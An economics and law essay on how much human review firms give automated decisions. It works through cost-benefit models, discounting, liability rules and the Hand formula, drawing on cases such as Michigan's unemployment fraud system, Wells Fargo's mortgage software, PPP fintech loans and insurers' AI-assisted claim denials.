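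Michigan accused about 40,000 people of unemployment benefits fraud. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reports that more than 20,000 were wrongly accused and gives an error rate of 93%, which implies that the rate covers only part of the 40,000. Carr counts all 40,000 as wrongly accused. The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

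Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Claimants sued the same year. The state refunded some of the money it had taken, but fought the claim for further damages until the Michigan Supreme Court allowed that claim to proceed in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. By the time of the agreement, one director of the agency had been moved to other work, another had resigned and a third had been replaced.

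Checking 40,000 accusations would have cost $200,000 at the insurer's $5 each, or $4 million at a more realistic $100. Discounted over ten years at 3%, the settlement alone comes to $14.9 million. A manager with the insurer's 12% discount rate and 15% chance of leaving would value it at $1.3 million, and might well conclude that the $100 checks weren't worth the money. The errors were known before the ten years were up, since public criticism had forced changes by 2015, but a manager who thinks only about costs will respond to when the payment is due.

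### Wells Fargo's mortgage software

The bank Wells Fargo used software to decide whether borrowers in trouble qualified for easier mortgage terms, which could save them from foreclosure. From April 2010, the software overstated lawyers' fees in some cases, so it turned down borrowers who should have qualified. The errors stayed hidden from these borrowers, who couldn't see the calculation and had no particular reason to suspect it.

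The bank corrected the error in October 2015 but did not disclose it until its quarterly report of August 2018. It had wrongly denied or failed to offer new terms to about 625 customers, and about 400 of them had lost their homes. In November 2018, after a wider review, it raised the figures to about 870 customers affected and 545 homes lost. It first set aside $8 million for compensation, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $18.5 million to settle a lawsuit by borrowers who had lost their homes.

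John Stumpf, the chief executive for most of the time the software was wrong, had retired in October 2016. Checking only that the software's total met the rule would have missed the fault, as with Robodebt. A reviewer who independently calculated the fees for a sample of refused borrowers could have found it years before the bank paid anyone.

### Missing data and fading skills

A firm that stops reviewing decisions also stops learning how often its software is wrong. Suppose the insurer no longer reviews medium-risk claims and a software update raises the error rate on them from 1% to 2%. The extra errors cost society $4.5 million a year. If the firm learns of errors only when the losses arrive five years later, $22.5 million of extra harm will have built up before it notices. With full review, corrections would rise from about 35 a week to 69, and somebody would probably notice within a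 few weeks. Even if the firm checked only 3,000 random claims a year, at a cost of $15,000, the expected number of corrections would rise from 18 to 36 a year.

The missing data also makes it harder to justify restarting reviews. A manager has to show that errors are common enough to warrant them, but without reviews has only complaints as evidence.

Reviewers' skills may fade too. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses a model in which experts learn from working through cases where the AI fails, and lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. If h is the share of cases they work through themselves, π the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting, their skill holds steady when φπh = γ(1 − h). The share they need is therefore

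h = γ/(φπ + γ)

As the AI improves and π falls, this share rises. Bauer, who credits the result to Singh and colleagues, calls it the reliability paradox. With his input figures, software developers would have to work through 75% of cases themselves, and radiologists, whose AI fails less often, 92%. He did not estimate those inputs, but chose them to roughly match the order of magnitude of published evidence.

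With Bauer's learning and forgetting rates for auditors and the insurer's average error probability of 1%, h would be 98%. No insurer would automate claims on those terms, but the figure is probably much too high because it assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct decision. If they learned half as much from a correct decision as from a failure, h would fall to 54%. The insurer could also give all its reviews to a small team, whose members would stay in practice even if the software decided most claims alone. Planting errors would also help, because it would give reviewers more failures to learn from without making the software worse.

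The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Bauer summarises, found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they had used an AI system and 22.4% afterwards. Other researchers dispute that the AI caused the drop, and the study's analysis has since been corrected. A proportional fall would lower the insurer's detection rate from 0.6 to 0.47 and the value of a medium-risk review from $9 to $7.10, so review would still be worthwhile. But if the detection rate fell below 0.33 during a few years without review, an insurer following the break-even rule would not resume it, even if the pause was meant to be a temporary saving.

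### Customers who leave after a mistake

A firm may check carefully because it fears losing customers, and this fear is stronger the more it cares about the future. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model businesses that buy answers from AI models, check them privately and resell them. A customer who gets a false answer leaves for good. The seller will bear the cost of checking only if it is no more than

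δ × (reduction in the chance of a false answer) × V

where V is the profit the seller expects from keeping the customer and δ is the weight it gives to the next period. If δ is zero, no seller checks anything. In the paper's numerical example, more patient sellers check more. Prices also have to exceed costs, because a seller that makes no profit from a customer has nothing to lose.

For the insurer, reviewing a medium-risk claim reduces the chance of an uncorrected error by 0.6 percentage points. If customers left a year after an error, a firm with a 12% discount rate would recover the cost of the review only if a customer's future business was worth at least $933. If they left after five years, the minimum would be $1,470 for the firm and $3,310 for a manager who might leave the firm before then. Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that customers notice a false answer at once, so their model leaves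 out errors that surface later, which reputation does least to prevent. Reputation also prevents errors only when customers can go elsewhere, and an unemployed person in Michigan couldn't choose another unemployment agency.

### Making the manager count late losses

Firms can try to change what the manager stands to lose, for example with a clawback, which lets the firm take back a bonus. Suppose the insurer pays its claims manager 1% of any savings. Dropping medium-risk review saves $1.5 million this year and earns the manager $15,000, but leads to $2.7 million in losses five years later. A clawback is too weak here because, at a 12% discount rate, even a certain repayment of the $15,000 in five years would be worth only $8,500 today.

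Deferred pay works better. If the insurer holds the bonus for five years and subtracts 1% of the losses before paying it, nothing is left, so the manager gains nothing by dropping the reviews. The discount rate no longer matters, because the saving and the loss count on the same date. The chance that the manager will leave doesn't matter either, provided the manager can still collect the bonus afterwards. But the firm has to find the losses before it can subtract them, and a deferred bonus gives the manager a reason not to look for errors. Somebody else should therefore choose and check a random sample of decisions.

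Existing clawbacks also tend to cover other kinds of failure. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 requires listed companies to recover excess incentive pay when they correct their financial statements, but only for the previous three years. Thousands of wrongly refused claims might never require such a correction. Wells Fargo's board did recover pay from Stumpf after he retired, but that was because employees had opened accounts without customers' permission.

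A reserve for latent errors brings the loss into this year's accounts. If the insurer had to set aside the expected cost of the errors it chose not to catch, dropping medium-risk review would add more to its expenses than it saved. The manager and investors would see the loss at once, which would remove the temptation in Stein's model. But if the reserve covered only the insurer's own share of the harm, dropping the reviews would still look profitable.

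Accounting rules usually let a company record a loss from its own errors only once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, which is one reason Wells Fargo recorded its $8 million so late. Insurers already estimate claims for accidents that nobody has reported yet, so they have the expertise to estimate losses from their own mistakes. Managers would have to be kept from drawing on the reserve, which is meant to discipline them, since 28% of the executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues said they would draw on existing reserves to meet an earnings target.

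Limitation periods, which set how long victims have to bring a claim, can remove liability for an error altogether. If patients had three years from a refusal and typically discovered the mistake after five, the insurer would expect to pay almost nothing in damages. Starting the clock when the patient could reasonably have discovered the error would restore the liability. In Michigan, people had six months to give notice of a claim after the state took their money. The settlement therefore covered only those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit began, although the accusations went back to 2013. About 8,100 people were eligible, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

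Extending a limitation period that is already long would barely change the manager's decision. With a 12% discount rate and a 15% yearly chance of leaving, the manager values a dollar of damages due in ten years at six cents, and one due in fifteen years at less than two.

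## False approvals, false denials and who pays for them

The $600 that an error costs the insurer is an average over two kinds of mistake. In a false approval, the insurer pays a claim it should have refused, and in a false denial, it refuses a claim it should have paid. Suppose 40% of its errors are false approvals, which cost the insurer $1,500 each, and 60% are false denials, which cost claimants $1,500 each. The average error then costs the insurer $600 and other people $900, as before. But the insurer can tell an approval from a denial before anyone reviews it, so it can decide separately how many of each to review instead of relying on the average.

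### What the insurer would choose to check

If an approval is as likely to be wrong as a denial within each risk group, reviewing a medium-risk approval saves the insurer $9 on average (0.01 × 0.6 × $1,500), while reviewing a medium-risk denial saves it nothing. If the insurer considers only its own costs, it will therefore check the 160,000 approvals in the high-risk and medium-risk groups and no denials.

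| Decisions reviewed | Review rate | Insurer's cost | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-risk claims | 10% | $4.34 million | $10.1 million |
| High-risk and medium-risk approvals | 16% | **$3.56 million** | $12.6 million |
| All high-risk and medium-risk claims | 40% | $4.76 million | **$8.9 million** |

An insurer that couldn't separate approvals from denials would choose the first row. Reviewing only approvals saves it $780,000 a year but costs policyholders and others $3.24 million, because reviewers no longer catch false denials. The review rate rises from 10% to 16%, so a regulator who looked only at that rate would think oversight had improved.

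The insurer's incentive to review denials may be even weaker than this suggests. The $600 average treats a false denial as costing the insurer nothing, but the insurer gains from one because it keeps money it owes. If the average unpaid bill is $1,000, each review of a medium-risk denial costs the insurer $5 for the reviewer and another $6, on average, in claims it then has to pay.

### Money lost and money moved

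The table overstates the loss to society from false approvals because it counts every dollar of them. If the insurer pays a hospital twice for the same operation, the second payment only moves money from the insurer to the hospital, which economists call a transfer. Society loses only the resources that the mistake uses up, such as a surgeon's time on an operation the patient didn't need, or the work of getting the money back.

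Suppose 30% of a false approval is real loss, or $450, and the other $1,050 only changes hands. For now, suppose also that a false denial is still a real loss of $1,500. The value of one review then depends heavily on whose costs one counts:

| Decisions | Number a year | Value of a review to the insurer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk approvals | 40,000 | $54 | $16.20 |
| High-risk denials | 60,000 | $0 | $54 |
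| Medium-risk approvals | 120,000 | $9 | $2.70 |
| Medium-risk denials | 180,000 | $0 | $9 |
| Low-risk approvals | 240,000 | $1.50 | $0.45 |
| Low-risk denials | 360,000 | $0 | $1.50 |

At $5 a review, the insurer checks too many approvals. It spends $600,000 a year reviewing medium-risk ones and prevents only $324,000 of real loss. It also checks too few denials, and reviewing the high-risk and medium-risk ones would gain society $3.66 million a year. Neither problem is visible in the insurer's overall review rate.

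The 30% is an assumption. Reviewing the medium-risk approvals would be worthwhile for society if more than 56% of a false approval were real loss, or if reviews deterred enough false claims to save another $2.30 per review. Some people would also object to counting a cheat's gain as a benefit to society. On that view, a fraudulent approval costs society the full $1,500, although an honest double payment is still mostly a transfer.

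A false denial transfers money too, since the insurer keeps what it should have paid. If only 30% of that loss were real, reviewing a medium-risk denial would also be worth just $2.70. Two facts suggest the real share is larger. Some patients go without treatment, and the harm to their health can exceed the bill. And people buy insurance because losing $1,500 while ill hurts them more than paying $1,500 hurts an insurer. Reviewing medium-risk denials breaks even if the real loss is $833 per false denial.

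### Pandemic loans that the government guaranteed

The insurer looks for false approvals because it pays for them, but lenders in the US Paycheck Protection Program didn't pay for theirs. The programme gave small businesses forgivable loans during the pandemic to keep paying their workers. Private lenders made the loans, and the Small Business Administration (SBA) fully guaranteed them, according to *Small Business Administration Paycheck Protection Program Phase III Fraud Controls* (2022). Lenders collected $38 billion in fees, charging up to 5% of a loan and proportionally more on small ones, according to Texas McCombs' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*.

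Suppose a lender earns a $1,000 fee on a $20,000 loan, 12% of applications are fraudulent, and a reviewer catches 60% of those. Each review saves the government an average of $1,440. Even if only 30% of that is a real loss to society, the review is worth $432. But the lender loses money on each review, because it pays the reviewer and gives up an average of $72 in fees.

Fraud did appear to be common. In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) searched the loan records for four main warning signs:

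- businesses missing from state registers
- several businesses at one home address
- implausibly high pay per employee
- job numbers that contradicted the borrower's application to another relief programme

Texas McCombs reports that 12% of loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one of these signs. Among fintechs, which lend mostly online, the share was 23%. Suspicious lending by fintechs was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the programme. The government forgave suspicious loans about as often as other loans.

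A warning sign isn't proof of fraud, and fintechs had different customers from traditional lenders. In their 2021 draft, Griffin and colleagues counted 22.8% of fintech loans as going to companies with a formal legal structure, compared with 65.8% of loans from traditional lenders. But other evidence in the draft also suggested more fraud among fintech loans. In a sample of 150,000 individual borrowers, those who used fintechs were more than 3.5 times as likely to have a felony record.

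The guarantee can't explain the whole gap, because banks had it too. Banks also had existing customers, established compliance departments and reputations to protect. Still, some lenders understood that the SBA would bear the losses. A manager at the fintech Kabbage told his fraud specialists, "The risk here is not ours — it is SBA's risk," according to Michigan Public (2022). The Select Subcommittee's *How Fintechs Facilitated Fraud in the Paycheck Protection Program* (2022) found that Kabbage cut the staff who did most of its fraud and identity checks from 84 in April 2020 to 42 by June, while funding about $3.1 billion of loans in May and June.

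Light checking may be justified in an emergency, because delaying an honest application from a business that would close while it waited could do more harm than paying a false one. That argument supports less review in April 2020 than in 2021, when fintechs' suspicious lending was highest. It also doesn't justify paying for review that hardly happens. Blueacorn, another fintech, received over $1 billion in fees, according to the Select Subcommittee. It reviewed 1.7 million loans with one direct employee helping to process applications and otherwise relied almost entirely on contractors, according to House Oversight Democrats.

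### The applicants a lender never hears from again

An ordinary lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it learns about its bad loans and can review whether it should have approved them. It never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) uses records from a fintech that approves and prices loans with no human involvement. One set covers 79,251 funded loans, and another covers 125,345 applications, including refused ones. The lender eventually learns whether a funded borrower repaid. But even perfect records wouldn't show whether a refusal was a mistake, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay.

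Similar gaps would distort the insurer's estimates. Suppose it discovers half of its false approvals through later audits and a tenth of its false denials through complaints, so that it knows of 2,000 false approvals and 600 false denials. False approvals would then make up 77% of the errors it knows about but only 40% of the errors it makes. It would estimate that 0.1% of medium-risk denials are wrong instead of 1%, and that reviewing one is worth 90 cents to society instead of $9. It would therefore leave those denials unchecked even if it wanted to follow the social rule.

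A lender can look for false denials by approving a few applicants whom its software would refuse. Suppose it earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $600 on a default, and the software refuses a group with a predicted default rate of 20%. If the prediction is right, 500 test loans lose $20,000 on average. If only 10% of the group default, the test loans earn $15,000, and the lender learns that it should have been serving this group. The lender has a financial reason to run this test, because it loses profit whenever it turns away a good applicant. The insurer has no such reason to look for false denials. It could find them more cheaply, though, by having people review a random sample of denials, provided the reviewers don't tend to miss the same things as the software.

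In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) examined whether a reviewer can improve on a lender's software. They used data from LendingClub, a US platform that randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person. Among borrowers with identical visible credit profiles, those who were verified ended up with significantly higher interest rates than those who weren't. The increases also helped predict who would default, adding information that the software's rate didn't contain.

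High interest rates can push people into default, which would make the reviewers look more perceptive than they were. To separate the two explanations, Woo and colleagues used a shock to LendingClub's funding in 2016. They conclude that reviewers were mostly recognising risk that the software had missed, but suspect that some of the rate increases were plain caution. In their model, a reviewer who expects blame for a default, but none for overcharging a reliable borrower, will tend to raise rates.

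The comparison is valid only if loans were selected for verification more or less at random. According to LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source*, the company's models use hundreds of data points to select some applications for extra checks, and it conducts other checks at random. It had verified income or its source on 69.6% of the loans issued since 2008. If the models used information that Woo and colleagues didn't have, verified borrowers may have been riskier from the start. Even if the reviewers did price risk better, much of the benefit was a transfer from borrowers to investors through higher rates, so the review was probably worth more to the lending side than to society.

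### Appeals as review that the applicant pays for

The applicant bears part of the burden of an appeal, in time, effort and delay. If an appeal takes $100 worth of trouble, a patient who expects a 30% chance of success will appeal only if the bill is above $333. If the true chance is 80%, any bill above $125 would have been worth appealing. People who underestimate their chances, or are too ill to fill in the forms, lose money the insurer owed them.

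Appeals make better use of reviewers' time than random review does, because patients and their doctors know things about the case that the software doesn't and so tend to challenge denials that are likely to be wrong. But appeals do little to make the insurer careful. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 bills of $1,500, 12% of the patients appeal and win, and each appeal costs $200 to handle. The insurer pays $204,000 instead of the $1.5 million it owed. To wipe out that gain, each successful appeal would have to cost the insurer $12,500, including the bill itself.

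The latest American figures are in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

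As with the earlier Medicare Advantage figures, the reversal rate isn't the error rate of all denials. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, R the share of appeals that succeed and u the share of wrong decisions among the denials nobody appealed. If every appeal reaches the right result, the error rate among all denials is

aR + (1 − a)u

Here aR, the share of denials overturned on appeal, is 9.3%. The figures contain no information about u, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere between 9.3% and 97.8%. If 20% of denials were wrong, the figures would fit appeal rates of 46% among wrongly refused patients and 2.8% among rightly refused ones. If 60% were wrong, they would fit rates of 15% and 5.5%. An independent review of 1,000 randomly chosen denials would estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points.

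Differences between insurers are equally hard to interpret. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser reversed 51.0%, but people appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, compared with 19.9% of CVS's. In traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022. KFF also notes that some reversals happen because the first request lacked the necessary documents. In those cases, the software may have made the right decision based on the file it had.

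News coverage of nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need, often treats a reversal rate as an error rate. A lawsuit against its owner, UnitedHealth, alleges a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* traces that figure to the share of appeals that succeeded, and reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Successful appeals therefore establish an error in fewer than two of every 1,000 denials, and they don't show how many of the rest were wrong.

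### Laws that require a clinician

Insurers' costs and data give them little reason to check denials, so some lawmakers require them to. Medicare Advantage rules require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only licensed clinicians, not software alone, to make such denials. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each one personally.

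In the model, these laws set the review rate for medical denials at 100% and leave approvals alone. That is roughly the reverse of what the insurer would choose. They also raise the cost of a review, because a doctor costs more than a claims clerk. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how many claims the insurer denies. So far an approval has been as likely to be wrong as a denial, which implies that the software refuses 60% of all claims. Real health insurers refuse far fewer. If the insurer made the same 6,000 false denials but refused only 10% of the claims in each risk group, the errors would be much more concentrated:

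| If the law applies to every denial | 60% of claims denied | 10% of claims denied |
|---|---|---|
| Denials to review | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Average loss that one review prevents | $9 | $54 |
| Society's net gain at $5 a review | $2.4 million | $4.9 million |
| Society's net gain at $20 a review | −$6.6 million | $3.4 million |

If 10% of claims are denied and a review costs $5, even low-risk denials are worth checking, because 1% of them are wrong. If a review costs $20, they aren't, and exempting them would save society $660,000 a year. But the exemption would rely on the insurer's own risk scores, and the insurer would gain by scoring more denials as low-risk. At this denial rate, approvals would contain fewer errors. Reviewing a medium-risk approval would save the insurer only $4, less than the review costs, so the insurer would no longer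 overcheck that group.

A clinician requirement also makes small claims more expensive to refuse than to pay. If a review costs $20, an insurer loses money by refusing a $15 claim, however doubtful the claim is. Small false approvals would become more common, though most of the money lost to them is a transfer.

The bigger weakness is that the law fixes r but lets the insurer choose d. If a doctor earns $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50 and a one-second review costs about four cents. For 100,000 denials, the totals are $1.25 million and roughly $4,200. One-second reviews also catch almost no false denials, so the insurer keeps the money it owes on them.

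Cigna, another large American insurer, is accused of this. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that company doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files, citing internal documents and interviews with former executives. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. A lawsuit that Cigna is fighting alleges that doctors refused claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. On 30 October 2026, plan members asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. If the allegations are true, a person was involved in every refusal, but the detection rate was close to zero.

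Review can also become a formality when an employer penalises reviewers for disagreeing with the software. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers wanted clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes the tool's maker, rejects this account. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an Optum spokesperson calls the tool a guide for providers and families and says it doesn't make coverage decisions.

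The lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, has not yet resolved that dispute. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. The surviving claims rest on plan documents in which UnitedHealth told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Members say the company broke this promise, which works like a private version of a clinician law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement, what savings the company expected and how it evaluated the employees who recommended care, but the company can withhold the source code and underlying data.

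The plaintiffs' measure of damages doesn't require them to show which denials were wrong. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a review by clinicians that they didn't get. On this theory, even a member whose claims UnitedHealth always paid has overpaid. In August 2026, the company asked to add the defence that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, and the plaintiffs opposed this as too late. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

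A regulator could test for nominal review much sooner by planting 400 wrongful denials in an insurer's queue and stopping any that reviewers missed before they reached a patient. The test would measure the share of false denials that reviewers catch to within about five percentage points. A doctor who clicked through a batch at one a second would miss nearly all the planted denials. If 6% of denials are wrong and a clinician's review costs $20, a law requiring clinician review is worth its cost only if reviewers catch at least 22% of false denials.

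## The Hand formula as a legal standard for review

A law that requires a clinician to check every denial sets the firm's review rate. Courts more often let the firm choose the rate and decide, after somebody has been harmed, whether it took reasonable care. If it didn't, it was negligent and has to pay damages. The best-known American account of reasonable care, the Hand formula, closely resembles the break-even rule.

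### The barge with nobody on board

The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in the harbour after two men from a tug had readjusted the ropes. One barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat. But the bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

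The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < PL

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbour makes an accident more likely, and that a bargee must be able to go ashore at times. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

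The owner still recovered the full cost of the collision damage, because a bargee could not have prevented the collision. But the owner had to bear a third of the cost of the sinking, which a bargee could have prevented.

### Translating the formula into review

A reviewer, like a bargee, is there to notice problems in time. If the insurer leaves a claim unchecked, B is the review cost (c) and L is the severity. P is pd, the amount by which a review would lower the chance of harm, which is less than the error probability (p) because reviewers miss some errors. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a handout for law students, similarly defines a precaution's benefit as the amount by which it reduces the expected accident cost. The test therefore becomes c < pdL, which is the break-even rule.

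Reviewing a medium-risk claim costs $5 and prevents an expected loss of $9, so failing to review it is negligent. A court that used p for P would value the review at $15. It would still require review if reviewers caught only 30% of errors, even though each $5 review would then prevent only $4.50 of expected loss.

In practice, policyholders who sue over a wrongful refusal usually allege breach of contract or bad faith rather than negligence. The insurer in this example represents any firm whose automated decisions harm other people.

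### Total and marginal precaution

Someone whose low-risk claim the software wrongly refused might argue that the insurer should have reviewed everything. Full review costs $5 million a year and prevents $9 million of harm, so B is less than PL and full review seems to be required. But if the insurer already reviews 40% of claims, most of that $9 million is harm it already prevents. The court should compare the cost and benefit of the reviews that are missing:

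| Change in the review rate | Extra cost | Extra harm prevented | Negligent to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% (high-risk claims) | $0.5 million | $5.4 million | Yes |
| 10% to 40% (medium-risk claims) | $1.5 million | $2.7 million | Yes |
| 40% to 100% (low-risk claims) | $3.0 million | $0.9 million | No |

John Prather Brown worked out this marginal version of the test in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973). A little more care lowers total cost as long as it costs less than the loss it prevents, so a court can use the test to find the social optimum only by applying it to small increases in care.

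Judging review in large steps can also excuse a careless firm. An insurer that reviewed only 10% of claims could point out that reviewing all the rest would cost $4.5 million and prevent only $3.6 million of harm. But reviewing just the medium-risk claims would still be worthwhile. Claimants usually propose the precaution they say the firm should have taken, so they have good reason to choose a narrow one.

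### Why the firm would comply

Suppose that all losses from errors fall on outsiders, so that without liability the insurer would review nothing. A court sets the standard at the socially optimal rate, r*, and makes the insurer pay for all the harm from its errors if it reviews less than that. Let C(r) be the cost of reviewing and H(r) the harm that remains. An insurer that meets the standard pays only C(r*). One that falls short pays C(r) + H(r). Because r* minimises the sum of the two,

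C(r) + H(r) ≥ C(r*) + H(r*) > C(r*)

Meeting the 40% standard costs the insurer $2.0 million. Reviewing 10% would cost it $10.1 million, of which $9.6 million is damages. Reviewing more than 40% would only add to its costs, because it owes no damages once it meets the standard. The insurer therefore reviews 40%, which is the social optimum.

The remaining 4,600 errors cost outsiders $6.9 million a year in uncompensated losses. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises the formula from within law and economics for leaving other people to bear such reasonable risks. Strict liability would make the insurer pay for these errors too, which would also affect how many decisions it automates.

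### When few victims sue

If only a share s of victims sue and win, an insurer that reviews 10% of claims pays $0.5 million for review plus $9.6 million × s in damages. Meeting the standard would cost it $1.5 million more in review, so it complies only if s is above 16%.

Under that calculation, a negligent insurer pays for every error, including those that reviewers would have missed. In *Carroll Towing*, the court instead distinguished between the damage that the missing bargee would have prevented and the rest. Under that approach, the insurer owes damages only for the 1,800 errors that medium-risk review would have corrected. Those errors cost $2.7 million, so the insurer complies only if more than 56% of victims sue. If fewer than about 9% sue, it reviews nothing under either approach.

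Nobody can tell which 1,800 of the 3,000 medium-risk errors a reviewer would have caught. Courts usually ask whether the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. With a detection rate of 0.6, the answer is yes for all 3,000, and the insurer complies if more than 33% of victims sue. But if the detection rate were 0.45, the answer would be no for every victim, and the insurer could skip medium-risk review without owing damages, even though a review would still be worth $6.75 to society.

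Even 16% may be optimistic. Patients appealed only 11.5% of the Medicare Advantage refusals that KFF counted, and suing is harder than appealing. Few lawyers would take a single case worth $1,500, though a class action can bring in thousands of victims at once. A court could also award more than the loss, but damages would have to exceed eleven times the loss if 5% of victims sued and the insurer owed only for preventable errors.

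### Hidden effort, uncertain standards and custom

A court can count reviews more easily than it can judge their quality, so a negligence standard has the same weakness as a law that requires review by a clinician. If reviewers click through the files without examining them, the insurer still meets the 40% standard and owes no damages for the harm they fail to prevent, unless the court has evidence of the detection rate.

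The firm may also not know how much care the court will require. John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) that this uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care or too much. A firm may take too little because it might escape liability anyway, or too much because it might be held liable even if it takes the right amount.

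If the insurer thinks there is an even chance a court would find 40% review negligent, and every victim sues, its expected cost is $5.45 million. Reviewing everything costs $5.0 million and removes the risk, so the insurer does that, at a net cost to society of $2.1 million. But if it owes damages only for the harm that the missing reviews would have prevented, reviewing the low-risk decisions could save it at most $0.9 million, so it would stay at 40%.

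Industry custom is a clearer standard, though not necessarily a good one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court heard a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug companies didn't supply them. The court still found the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device.

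The same can happen with review. If every insurer bears $600 of each $1,500 loss, each will do best for itself by reviewing 10% of claims. A court that treated this custom as reasonable care would turn the private optimum into the legal standard. Jurors may be inclined to do so. Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, found that laypeople give more weight to what others customarily do than to whether a precaution is worth its cost.

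### Whether negligence can handle AI

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, online Digest), Htin argues that B, the burden of precaution, becomes undefined when people can't verify an AI system's output. For example, a hospital might buy software because it finds tumours from patterns that no doctor can see. Doctors can't verify such a finding with their own senses, so the burden "effectively approaches infinity" and the formula either breaks down or excuses everyone.

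When a doctor studies a scan for five minutes and learns nothing, the burden is small but the detection rate is zero. Under the formula, skipping this check isn't negligent. The hospital may still be negligent for not ordering a biopsy, or for not testing the software on past patients with confirmed diagnoses, since each of those precautions has its own burden and benefit.

Htin's warning about hindsight is more convincing. Once a court knows that a decision was wrong, a $5 review with a detection rate of 0.6 seems to have been worth $900, even for a low-risk claim where it was worth $1.50 before the decision. When an older machine fails, an expert can often find the broken part and explain what the maker should have foreseen. Htin argues that this is seldom possible with AI failures, which tempts courts to infer carelessness from the accident itself.

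To make the burden concrete, Htin proposes that firms using AI must design the reviewer's job around what people can do. A court system might, for example, have judges enter their reasoning before they see a risk score. When a system caused unexplained harm, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and the firms using their systems would both have to monitor those systems and report failures, which would give courts better estimates of P.

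A court could check whether a firm met these duties more easily than whether a reviewer paid attention. But a firm can follow a standard and still omit a precaution that is worth its cost. A low B and a high L don't establish breach without P, so Htin is wrong to claim that breach will be "mathematically evident" if a firm skips the design steps to save money and serious harm follows.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives negligence a qualified defence, though he writes about companies that develop general-purpose AI models rather than firms that review decisions. He argues that a general duty of care covers harms that narrower rules miss, such as those from models a company uses only internally. He says it also lets courts consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer, which stricter rules might suppress.

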